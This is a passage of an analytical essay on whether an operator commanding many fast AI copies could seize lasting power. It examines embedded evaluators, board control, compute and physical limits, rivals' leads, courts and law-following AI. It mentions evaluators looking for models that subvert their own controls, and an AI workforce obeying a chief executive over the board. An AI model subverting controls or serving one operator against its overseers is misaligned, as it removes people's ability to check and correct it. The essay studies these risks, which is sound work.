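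The criticism of METR's independence seems overstated, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because a company that can turn down one evaluator and invite another has considerable control over its own supervision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

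OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

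In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

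Most of OpenAI's programme is about whether a model will disobey. Apollo's team, for example, is looking for models that subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. An obedient model could easily pass that test while helping an executive do something improper. To catch the executive, an evaluator would need to know who was using the models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Forethought wants companies to disclose this information. Amodei suggests that companies promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

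Anthropic's plans come somewhat closer to this. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how a company builds its models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on this kind of work. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators' work.

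An evaluator assigned to something else might still notice an executive's strange requests, or hear about them from an engineer. If AI did nearly all of a company's work, six outsiders could be a fairly large share of the people who knew what was happening there.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

Amodei warns that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. Anthropic's own governance is unusual. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangements in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public.

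The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

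On paper, no single person controls Anthropic. A board with a majority chosen by the trust could presumably dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees have no shares that would make them richer if the company took a dangerous risk. But public shareholders have almost no control, so they can't push the company to cut corners on safety, and they can't do much to stop the founders and trustees if both agree on something everyone else opposes.

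A board also has to find out about a problem in time. If AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei estimates, each copy could do ten months to eight years of human thinking in the month between two board meetings. Directors who receive a summary of that work have to trust its author, which may well be the chief executive's AI.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was back within a week. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless he returned. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI had been doing most of their work, the threat would have put much less pressure on the board. The outcome might then have depended on whether the AI took instructions from the board or from Altman.

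## Material limits: computing power, experiments and physical work

OpenAI's employees could pressure the company in 2023 by threatening to leave, because it needed their work. An operator with an AI workforce would depend less on employees and more on chips, electricity and buildings. Premise 4 is that the operator's gains become lasting power before others respond. Fast thinking helps with this only if the plan's physical work can also be done in time.

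### Counting cooling towers

Epoch AI measures the computing power of data centres in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million by Epoch AI's count. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000, or 7 percent as many, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

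The researchers estimated that number from satellite photographs they had bought, rather than getting it from Huawei. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat the units could remove. This let them estimate how much power the computers could use, and then how many chips Huawei could have installed. Water vapour above a cooling tower and a colour blur around moving fans suggested that the computers were running. The photographs also show that villages had been demolished to make room. The method is rough, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but it shows how hard it is to hide a large data centre.

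However, photographs don't show what the chips are computing, so they wouldn't reveal that an operator had switched a data centre from answering customers' questions to undermining a competitor.

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten copies if each needs about 10¹⁴, as Karnofsky assumed. On that assumption, Colossus 2 could run about 11 million copies and Horinger about 800,000. The real numbers would be lower because chips seldom reach full speed. They would be ten times lower again under the central estimate in Cotra's report, which puts the computing power needed per copy ten times higher.

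Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and uses 170 megawatts for computing. That comes to about $7,900 and 210 watts per copy, roughly the body heat of two people. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, a copy costs less than a skilled worker's annual salary in a rich country. The main limit is therefore how quickly an operator can get more chips.

The record size for a computing site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. No company has kept a large lead for long, and the record passed between sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta five times from October 2025 to May 2026.

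AI developers also rent much of their computing power. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceX, which owns it and develops competing models. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks. An operator that rents its chips could lose the AI systems working for it if the owner switched the chips off.

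A state has more control over the owners of its data centers, but it still needs chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's plentiful electricity could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, largely because American export controls restrict what Huawei can make. Advanced memory is especially scarce. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

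Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 still exaggerates the overall gap between American and Chinese data centres. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. These figures include data centres that do ordinary computing, where China is less far behind.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

Data centres need land, and local voters can sometimes limit their development. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

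The results included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 20 megawatts, about an eighth of what Horinger uses.

Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, pollution and water. Citizens, rather than officials, proposed more than half of the measures. High electricity bills give people enough reason to obstruct an operator, even if they don't suspect a plot.

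A town's ban probably won't stop a company that can build in the next county. State-wide rules are harder to avoid. In July 2026, New York paused new large data centres for a year (Mayo, 2026, *AI Data Centers*). If the record size for a data centre keeps growing at its recent rate, the largest site will be 3.3 times bigger by the time a company resumes after a one-year delay. But these measures mainly restrict new buildings, so they do little to restrain an operator who already has enough chips.

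### One chip, one job

A chip running a copy of an AI for one purpose can't run another copy for something else at the same time. An operator with a million copies and 50 targets can assign an average of only 20,000 copies to each target. Under premise 3, an AI can work on many weaknesses at once, but it can't assign all its copies to each of them.

AI companies already have to divide their computing power between research, training new models and running existing ones for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers do this. Customers' demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Assigning copies of an AI to a secret project would therefore lose its operator a lot of sales.

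Improving an AI can also take computing power away from using it. Suppose a developer uses half its computing power for six months to train a successor that can do twice as much work per chip. It loses three months' worth of work during training and needs another three months with the new model to make this up, so it gets ahead only after month nine. If rivals will respond in month eight, the developer would have done more by then if it had kept the old model and run it on all its chips.

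Better software could loosen these limits without new buildings. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which AI systems that do research improve algorithms, which lets the same chips run more of these systems. The loop speeds up if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research don't settle whether this condition holds, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance it does.

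If an operator could double its AI workforce without adding buildings, rivals would learn much less about its strength from satellite photographs. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and chips being used for tests can't run more researchers.

Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow this kind of growth eventually, so that progress levels off in an S-shaped curve. Developers may use much of their new computing power for AI research or simulations. Tasks that only people can do may hold up everything else, which would increase the pressure to automate them. They say nobody knows when such obstacles will start to matter, and they leave robotics and legal constraints out of their forecast.

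### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Even with unlimited chips, an AI may have to wait for experiments. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, builds a theory around this delay. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an agent's impact on the world into three parts:

impact = IKC + KC + C

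I stands for intelligence, K for useful knowledge and C for control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers the effects of control alone, such as the famine a dictator can cause while understanding nothing about farming.

If K is 0.5 and control (C) is 0.2, the impact is 0.3 with no intelligence and 0.4 with maximum intelligence. Doubling control to 0.4 raises the impact to 0.6 even with no intelligence. Much of this result follows from how the formula is built, because control has a term of its own and intelligence doesn't. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

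Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements that later physicists had to explain. A superintelligence would start with far more knowledge, but Luuk thinks it too would have to wait for evidence that nobody has collected yet.

A catastrophe within a couple of weeks would require a superintelligence to have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, and then quickly turn it into control. Someone, or the AI itself, would then have to misuse that power at once. Luuk argues that getting the knowledge is usually slow because it takes experiments, and that turning it into control can be slow when approvals are required.

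The argument from speed and scale belongs mostly in the KC term, since it relies on what capable people already know how to do. An operator who uses ordinary methods to ruin a competitor needs few scientific discoveries. Luuk's point about experiments therefore matters less for this operator than for Bostrom's AI, which invents new technology, but the point about control matters just as much.

### What a better guess is worth

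Luuk measures intelligence by how well an agent chooses which idea to test next. With probability β, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise, it picks at random. A share r of the untested ideas would work. The chance that the next test succeeds is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and comparing two agents gives

M = (βH + (1 − βH)r) / (βL + (1 − βL)r)

Here βH belongs to the better chooser and βL to the worse one. M is how many times sooner the better chooser can expect to find something that works.

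For example, take βH = 0.9, βL = 0.1 and r = 0.1. The better agent succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91 percent of its tests, and the worse one on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent, so M is about 4.8. If half of all ideas would work, M falls to 1.7, because picking at random already does fairly well. If almost none would work, M approaches βH / βL = 9, which is its maximum however hard the problem is.

The ceiling of 9 depends on which two agents are compared. Against an agent that picks almost at random, with β = 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000. The formula shows that a better chooser's advantage is limited, but it doesn't measure how much better than people a superintelligence would choose.

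### Six simulated worlds

Luuk then simulated agents searching through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most of the simulated worlds also contained useless hypotheses, either three or nine for every real one. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. In two of the worlds, ten hypotheses also required approval, so testing each of them took 20 units if the test was digital and 500 if it was physical. Luuk ran each combination of agent and world 100 times.

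| Simulated world | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Strong agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect agent (β = 1) | Strong agent's speed-up over ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the knowledge already known, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% already known, three useless ideas per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% already known | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with required approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
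| Physical, 10% already known | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with required approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two worlds illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence brings a large speed-up only when most ideas are useless, and the speed-up is large there because the ordinary agent takes longer. The strong agent needs about 12 or 13 units in both worlds.

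Required approvals in the digital world reduce the strong agent's speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8. Amdahl's law applies again, because an agent with little other work spends most of its time waiting for them. Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately.

That is true of the ratios, but premise 4 depends on how long the agent takes compared with how long others take to respond. Approvals add 41 units to the strong agent's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's. Even with approvals, the strong agent finishes in 51.5 units, well before the ordinary agent finishes without them. If rivals needed 60 units to react, the approvals would not delay the strong agent long enough for them to respond.

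The simulation may also underestimate approvals, because it treats them only as delays. A real official can refuse.

Luuk assumed that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. A perfect agent runs about nine tests in either world, so it needs 902 units of time in the physical world and 9.4 in the digital world, a 96-fold difference. This result mostly restates the assumption, and the actual difference depends on how long real experiments take.

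Some experiments take a long time. In drug development, chemists may need days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and didn't detect it until 2012. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence, and it might indeed need fewer experiments than we do. Luuk replies that a prediction becomes knowledge only when somebody confirms it. But an operator might not need that much certainty, and could skip the last experiment and act on a theory that is 90 percent likely to be right.

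### Eleven ordinary copies

Luuk's simulation is seriously limited as evidence about speed and scale. Its agents test one idea at a time, and all take equally long to run a test, so the simulation leaves out the effects of running more copies or testing faster.

In the example above, an ordinary agent succeeds on 19 percent of its tests. If eleven copies of it choose independently and each tests one idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹¹, or about 90 percent, compared with 91 percent for one strong agent. So eleven ordinary copies can replace one much better thinker in a round of tests, provided they don't all choose the same idea.

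They also need eleven sets of equipment, which is easy if each test is a computer program but much harder if each needs a laboratory. Buying eleven laboratories would attract attention.

In an appendix, Luuk accepts that parallel tests allow more experiments but argues that they often can't shorten the wait for the decisive ones. A trial that has to follow patients for a year takes a year, however many other trials run beside it. In Luuk's physical world, a chain of nine discoveries, each depending on the one before, takes at least 900 units of time even with a million copies.

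An AI might speed up the tests themselves by simulating experiments or designing better instruments. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, but replies that people would first have to check any new method against reality. Once checked, the method could still save time on every later test, and the model leaves out that saving.

Faster testing helps an agent most when it relies on many attempts. Suppose a new method takes 1,000 units to develop and check, and cuts each physical test from 100 units to 10. The ordinary agent, which runs about 88 tests, would finish in roughly 1,880 units instead of 8,753. The perfect agent runs only nine tests and would take about 1,090 units instead of 902, so it would do better keeping the old method.

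Simulation is limited by how well people already understand the subject. Engineers can test a wing design on a computer because they know the equations for airflow and have checked the results in wind tunnels for decades. Nobody can simulate a human body as reliably, let alone a parliament.

An operator may also need to experiment on people's behaviour. A company can see within weeks whether a price cut is taking customers from a rival, but it may have to wait a year for a vote to learn whether its lobbying worked. Such experiments also alert the people involved.

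Luuk doesn't claim that the simulation, which leaves out competition between agents, describes real AI systems. Luuk also concedes that purely digital routes can be fast, such as financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems by anyone with the right credentials. The Binance thieves moved $6.3 billion in under four hours and needed no new knowledge of physics to do it. For such cases, Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", such as by requiring physical keys and approval by several people.

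### Capable and powerful

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that capability doesn't turn quickly into power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed the world, and they object to treating AI as a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. These happen at different speeds. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.

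American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but most of the productivity gains didn't arrive until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. To benefit fully, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the whole factory.

The essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the main disagreement is over whether greater capability brings greater power. Writers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it does, so they concentrate on keeping control of the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. The essay replies that profit and US-China rivalry will push companies and governments past many of the obstacles.

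*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Growth can start slowly and still become very fast later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about the economy as a whole, but less so about one determined operator. The operator only has to reorganise a single company or ministry, which it may have designed around AI from the start, and doesn't have to wait for every hospital and bank to adopt AI.

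Slow adoption of AI may even help the operator. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI will also spend those years without AI to defend its computers. Caution keeps AI from gaining power inside an institution, but it can also leave the institution too slow to respond to an AI outside it. This depends on the target, since slow adoption doesn't weaken a court that accepts only a judge's signature.

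### Robots that build robots

If physical work is the bottleneck, an AI could try to speed that up too. Researchers at Forethought call the result an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

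The first phase needs no robots, because an AI could watch through a camera and tell an inexperienced worker which bolt to loosen. Factories could then expand without waiting years to train experts. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay, Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

American aircraft production is a rough precedent for growth this fast in one industry, rising from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. But the government could direct steel, money and workers towards the war, and everyone knew what the factories were doing. An operator who needed millions of workers would depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

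The second phase removes that problem but takes time. Davidson and Hadshar thought that robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. At that rate, a country that started with 5 million robots, each as useful as one worker, would need about nine and a half years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Rivals would have years to notice and build their own robots.

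The podcast also discusses whether doubling times could eventually fall to a week, which would cut the same growth to less than ten weeks. The case for premise 4 is much stronger at that speed. But a weekly doubling would probably require technology far beyond today's, and therefore many of the slow experiments Luuk describes. By then, the AI would almost certainly have advantages beyond speed and numbers.

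Davidson and MacAskill think self-reinforcing growth is more plausible in physical industry than in software, and consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. They also suggest authoritarian states may have an advantage, and might come to dominate industry even if they lose the race to build AGI. China is the obvious candidate, since it does nearly a third of the world's manufacturing. It has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so comparing data centres alone could miss its main strength.

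An operator with only computers would start at a disadvantage. It could design a robot in an afternoon, but even with a lot of money, it would need the owners of existing factories and mines to sell it motors, steel and copper. Opening a new copper mine often takes more than a decade, much of it spent on exploration, studies and permits before construction starts.

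## Rivals, law and required approvals

A copper mine that takes ten years to open gives everyone else ten years to respond to whoever is opening it, but the time protects them only if they have a way to respond. Rivals may have AI of their own, courts may be able to take back what the operator has gained, and some officials can stop a plan by not signing it. Premise 4 fails if any of these responses works soon enough.

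### Ninety-three days

One way to measure a leading company's head start is how long an equally good model takes to become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with the first closed model to score as well on the same index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

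The gap has stayed in the same range for two years. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. (The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, which is how 64 became 93.)

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) estimates the lag at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

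The top companies are even closer to one another. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot between 53 and 58.

All these figures are for released models, and companies may have better ones in private. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it hadn't released. If a company uses each model for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model that seems three months behind is really seven months behind.

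The lag also measures only how good each copy is. A rival can download a model for free, but it still needs chips to run many copies. An operator that relies on speed and scale may therefore keep its lead in chips even after rivals have caught up with its models.

### A hundred-hour war

Whether a few months is a long lead depends on how much can happen in that time. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

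Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years might be worth as much once superintelligence arrives. At ten times the normal pace of progress, two or three years would equal 20 or 30, but three months would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 to 30 years, progress would have to be 80 to 120 times faster than normal.

Aschenbrenner says a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The AI scientists he imagines are also much smarter than any human scientist. His argument therefore has little bearing on an operator whose AIs are merely fast and numerous.

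The Gulf War is a good example of winning battles with better technology, but the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. An operator with a brilliant tank design would still have to get the tanks built. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. Political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so devastating only because Iraqi troops were much less skilled.

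Victory in the 1991 Gulf War did not give the coalition lasting power over Iraq, though it had set out only to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years. In Afghanistan, the United States had an enormous technological lead over the Taliban, but the Taliban retook the country after 20 years of war.

### Level 30 against level 15

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for world domination. If AI improves one level at a time, they suggest, a state may need something like level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. Supporters of a race seem to assume that, once AI reaches some level, it will be able to overpower AI just one level below.

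Such a lead would be hard to keep. Rivals can train their models on a leading model's answers, and determined states can steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can secure themselves against such theft within a few months. Poor security is dangerous in other ways, but it makes it harder for any one country to get far ahead.

An intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead anyway. But development at that speed would also increase the risk that people lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. Premise 4 might then be true only in situations where premise 5 is false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of this conclusive.

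They use a simple game to show how these doubts affect a state's choice. The numbers are the first state's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| First state's choice | Other state holds back | Other state races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the two philosophers' objections | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the other state does. On the revised numbers, racing is better if the other state races, but the two choices are equally good if the other state holds back. The two philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a cautious government might still race, because racing is never worse than holding back. The case against racing depends heavily on the philosophers' further claims that racing provokes the other side and that cooperation has benefits of its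 own.

### Leads that shrink

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, which he pictured as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

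He later found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 a year, so the rival is two years behind. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only about ten weeks to find those 100 ideas. The company would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay two years ahead.

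The company's own research speeds up too, so it could keep its two-year lead if it made all its discoveries itself and kept them secret. But if 90 percent of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas as well. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars with a strong wind behind both. The distance between them may grow slightly, but the second car takes less and less time to cover it.

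Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is possible if research is concentrated enough. If one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough. He also points out that a company doesn't have to defeat a government if it can gain control of one, for example through lobbying. Speed and scale would help more with lobbying than with war, since lobbying takes a lot of ordinary work and needs no new weapons.

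### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that fear falling behind might try to stop the leader instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under their proposal, if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none would try. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

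Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the idea deserves study but that it could only slow AI down. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make the same progress without huge data centres, so rivals would have no obvious target. The threats could also lead to war.

Deterrence is even less suited to an operator who uses many copies of an existing model, because rivals can't tell from satellite photographs what the copies are doing. A foreign power is also unlikely to risk war because one American company has ruined another, or because a president has gained too much control over the courts. People in those situations need their own country's laws to protect them.

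### What a court can take back

An operator who tricks someone into signing over a factory owns it only as long as others accept the sale. A court can cancel the sale, and the land registry will change the name back. Regulators can suspend a bank's licence, and a cloud company can end the contract of a customer who breaks its terms.

A regulator can act quickly when it can issue an order on its own. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI promptly blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

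Competition cases take much longer. In May 1998, the US government sued Microsoft over its treatment of competitors, including Netscape, which made a popular web browser. An appeals court confirmed in June 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. By then, Netscape had sold itself to AOL and lost most of its users, who didn't return after the ruling.

Speed therefore matters less for gains that a court can reverse later. A court can correct a share register as easily after five years as after five days, because other people keep the record. It can't revive a competitor whose customers and engineers have left, or recover Bitcoin from thieves it can't find. An operator who wants to own a company has to worry about courts for years, but if the aim is only to put the company out of business, that worry may end when it closes.

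The threat of damages can still deter such an operator. US competition law lets victims claim three times what they lost. Suppose an illegal tactic moves $1 billion from a competitor to the operator. The operator would owe $3 billion if it lost in court, so the tactic is profitable on average only if the chance of losing in court is below one in three. AI could lower that chance by making the tactic harder to trace, or raise it by helping the victim's lawyers search millions of emails for evidence.

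### Fifty pages for each company

In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began using ordinary consumer law to investigate the largest AI companies. News of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October, the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had started in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

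The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC can investigate practices that may be unfair or deceptive, which is very different from investigating a plan to seize power. But even when it is looking for misleading advertisements, it can require a company to hand over documents the company would never publish, and it can require executives to answer questions. Outside evaluators such as METR have no such power. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

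Anthropic had also warned investors that the government would probably continue to scrutinize it disproportionately. Companies under investigation often say this, but if it's true, it shows how a government could use the law against AI companies it dislikes while leaving alone those it favors.

Some members of Congress want to ban the most dangerous systems outright. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use, because it also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

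The narrower ban would stop an operator from using speed and copies to build a smarter AI, but not from running ten million copies of the AI it already has.

### An AI that refuses illegal orders

Investigators usually arrive after the harm is done, but an AI that refused to break the law could prevent it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen" that would do whatever their operator wanted, legal or not. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which it could do without giving them rights.

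Older proposals for making AI follow the law required programmers to translate laws into code, which is almost impossible for a word like "reasonable". Current models can read the law as lawyers do. They will sometimes misread it, as officials do. An AI could refuse to commit the clearest crimes and ask a person about less clear cases.

This would restore some of the protection that an operator removes by replacing people who can refuse. Because each copy would check its orders before acting, it would also work at the AI's own speed, unlike a court that takes three years to decide a case.

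The proposal for law-following AI is weak when the operator trained the AI, because the operator can also train it to ignore the law. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models too. A legal duty to use law-following AI would therefore need inspectors with access to the models. Many ways to ruin a competitor are also legal, such as cutting prices or hiring away its best staff, and a law-following AI would help with them.

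### Who enforces the law against the government?

A company that defies a court eventually has to deal with the police, but a president who commands the police doesn't have that problem. A leader who also controls the legislature can legalize a seizure of power before starting it. Law-following AI would then follow the new law, unless its designers had told it to put the constitution first and it could tell that the new law was unconstitutional.

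The law can still restrain a head of state if enough of its enforcers are independent. After President Yoon's failed attempt at martial law, South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office, but he couldn't do much in the meantime because parliament had impeached and suspended him within two weeks. Courts often work similarly, issuing a quick temporary order to prevent further harm while judges take their time over the final decision.

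This suggests that human slowness is less of a weakness than it seems. A court can think more slowly than the AI as long as it orders a halt before the gains become irreversible and people obey the order. If AI loyal to the president had replaced the officials and soldiers who obeyed South Korea's parliament, a faster court would not have helped.

### A second signature

Required approvals can stop a harmful act before it happens. In accounting, separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee might enter a payment that another has to approve.

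The British bank Barings let Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also run the office that recorded and settled his trades. He hid his losses for more than two years. When they came out in 1995, they had reached £827 million, and the 233-year-old bank collapsed. A company that used copies of one AI model both to prepare and to approve payments would be making much the same mistake.

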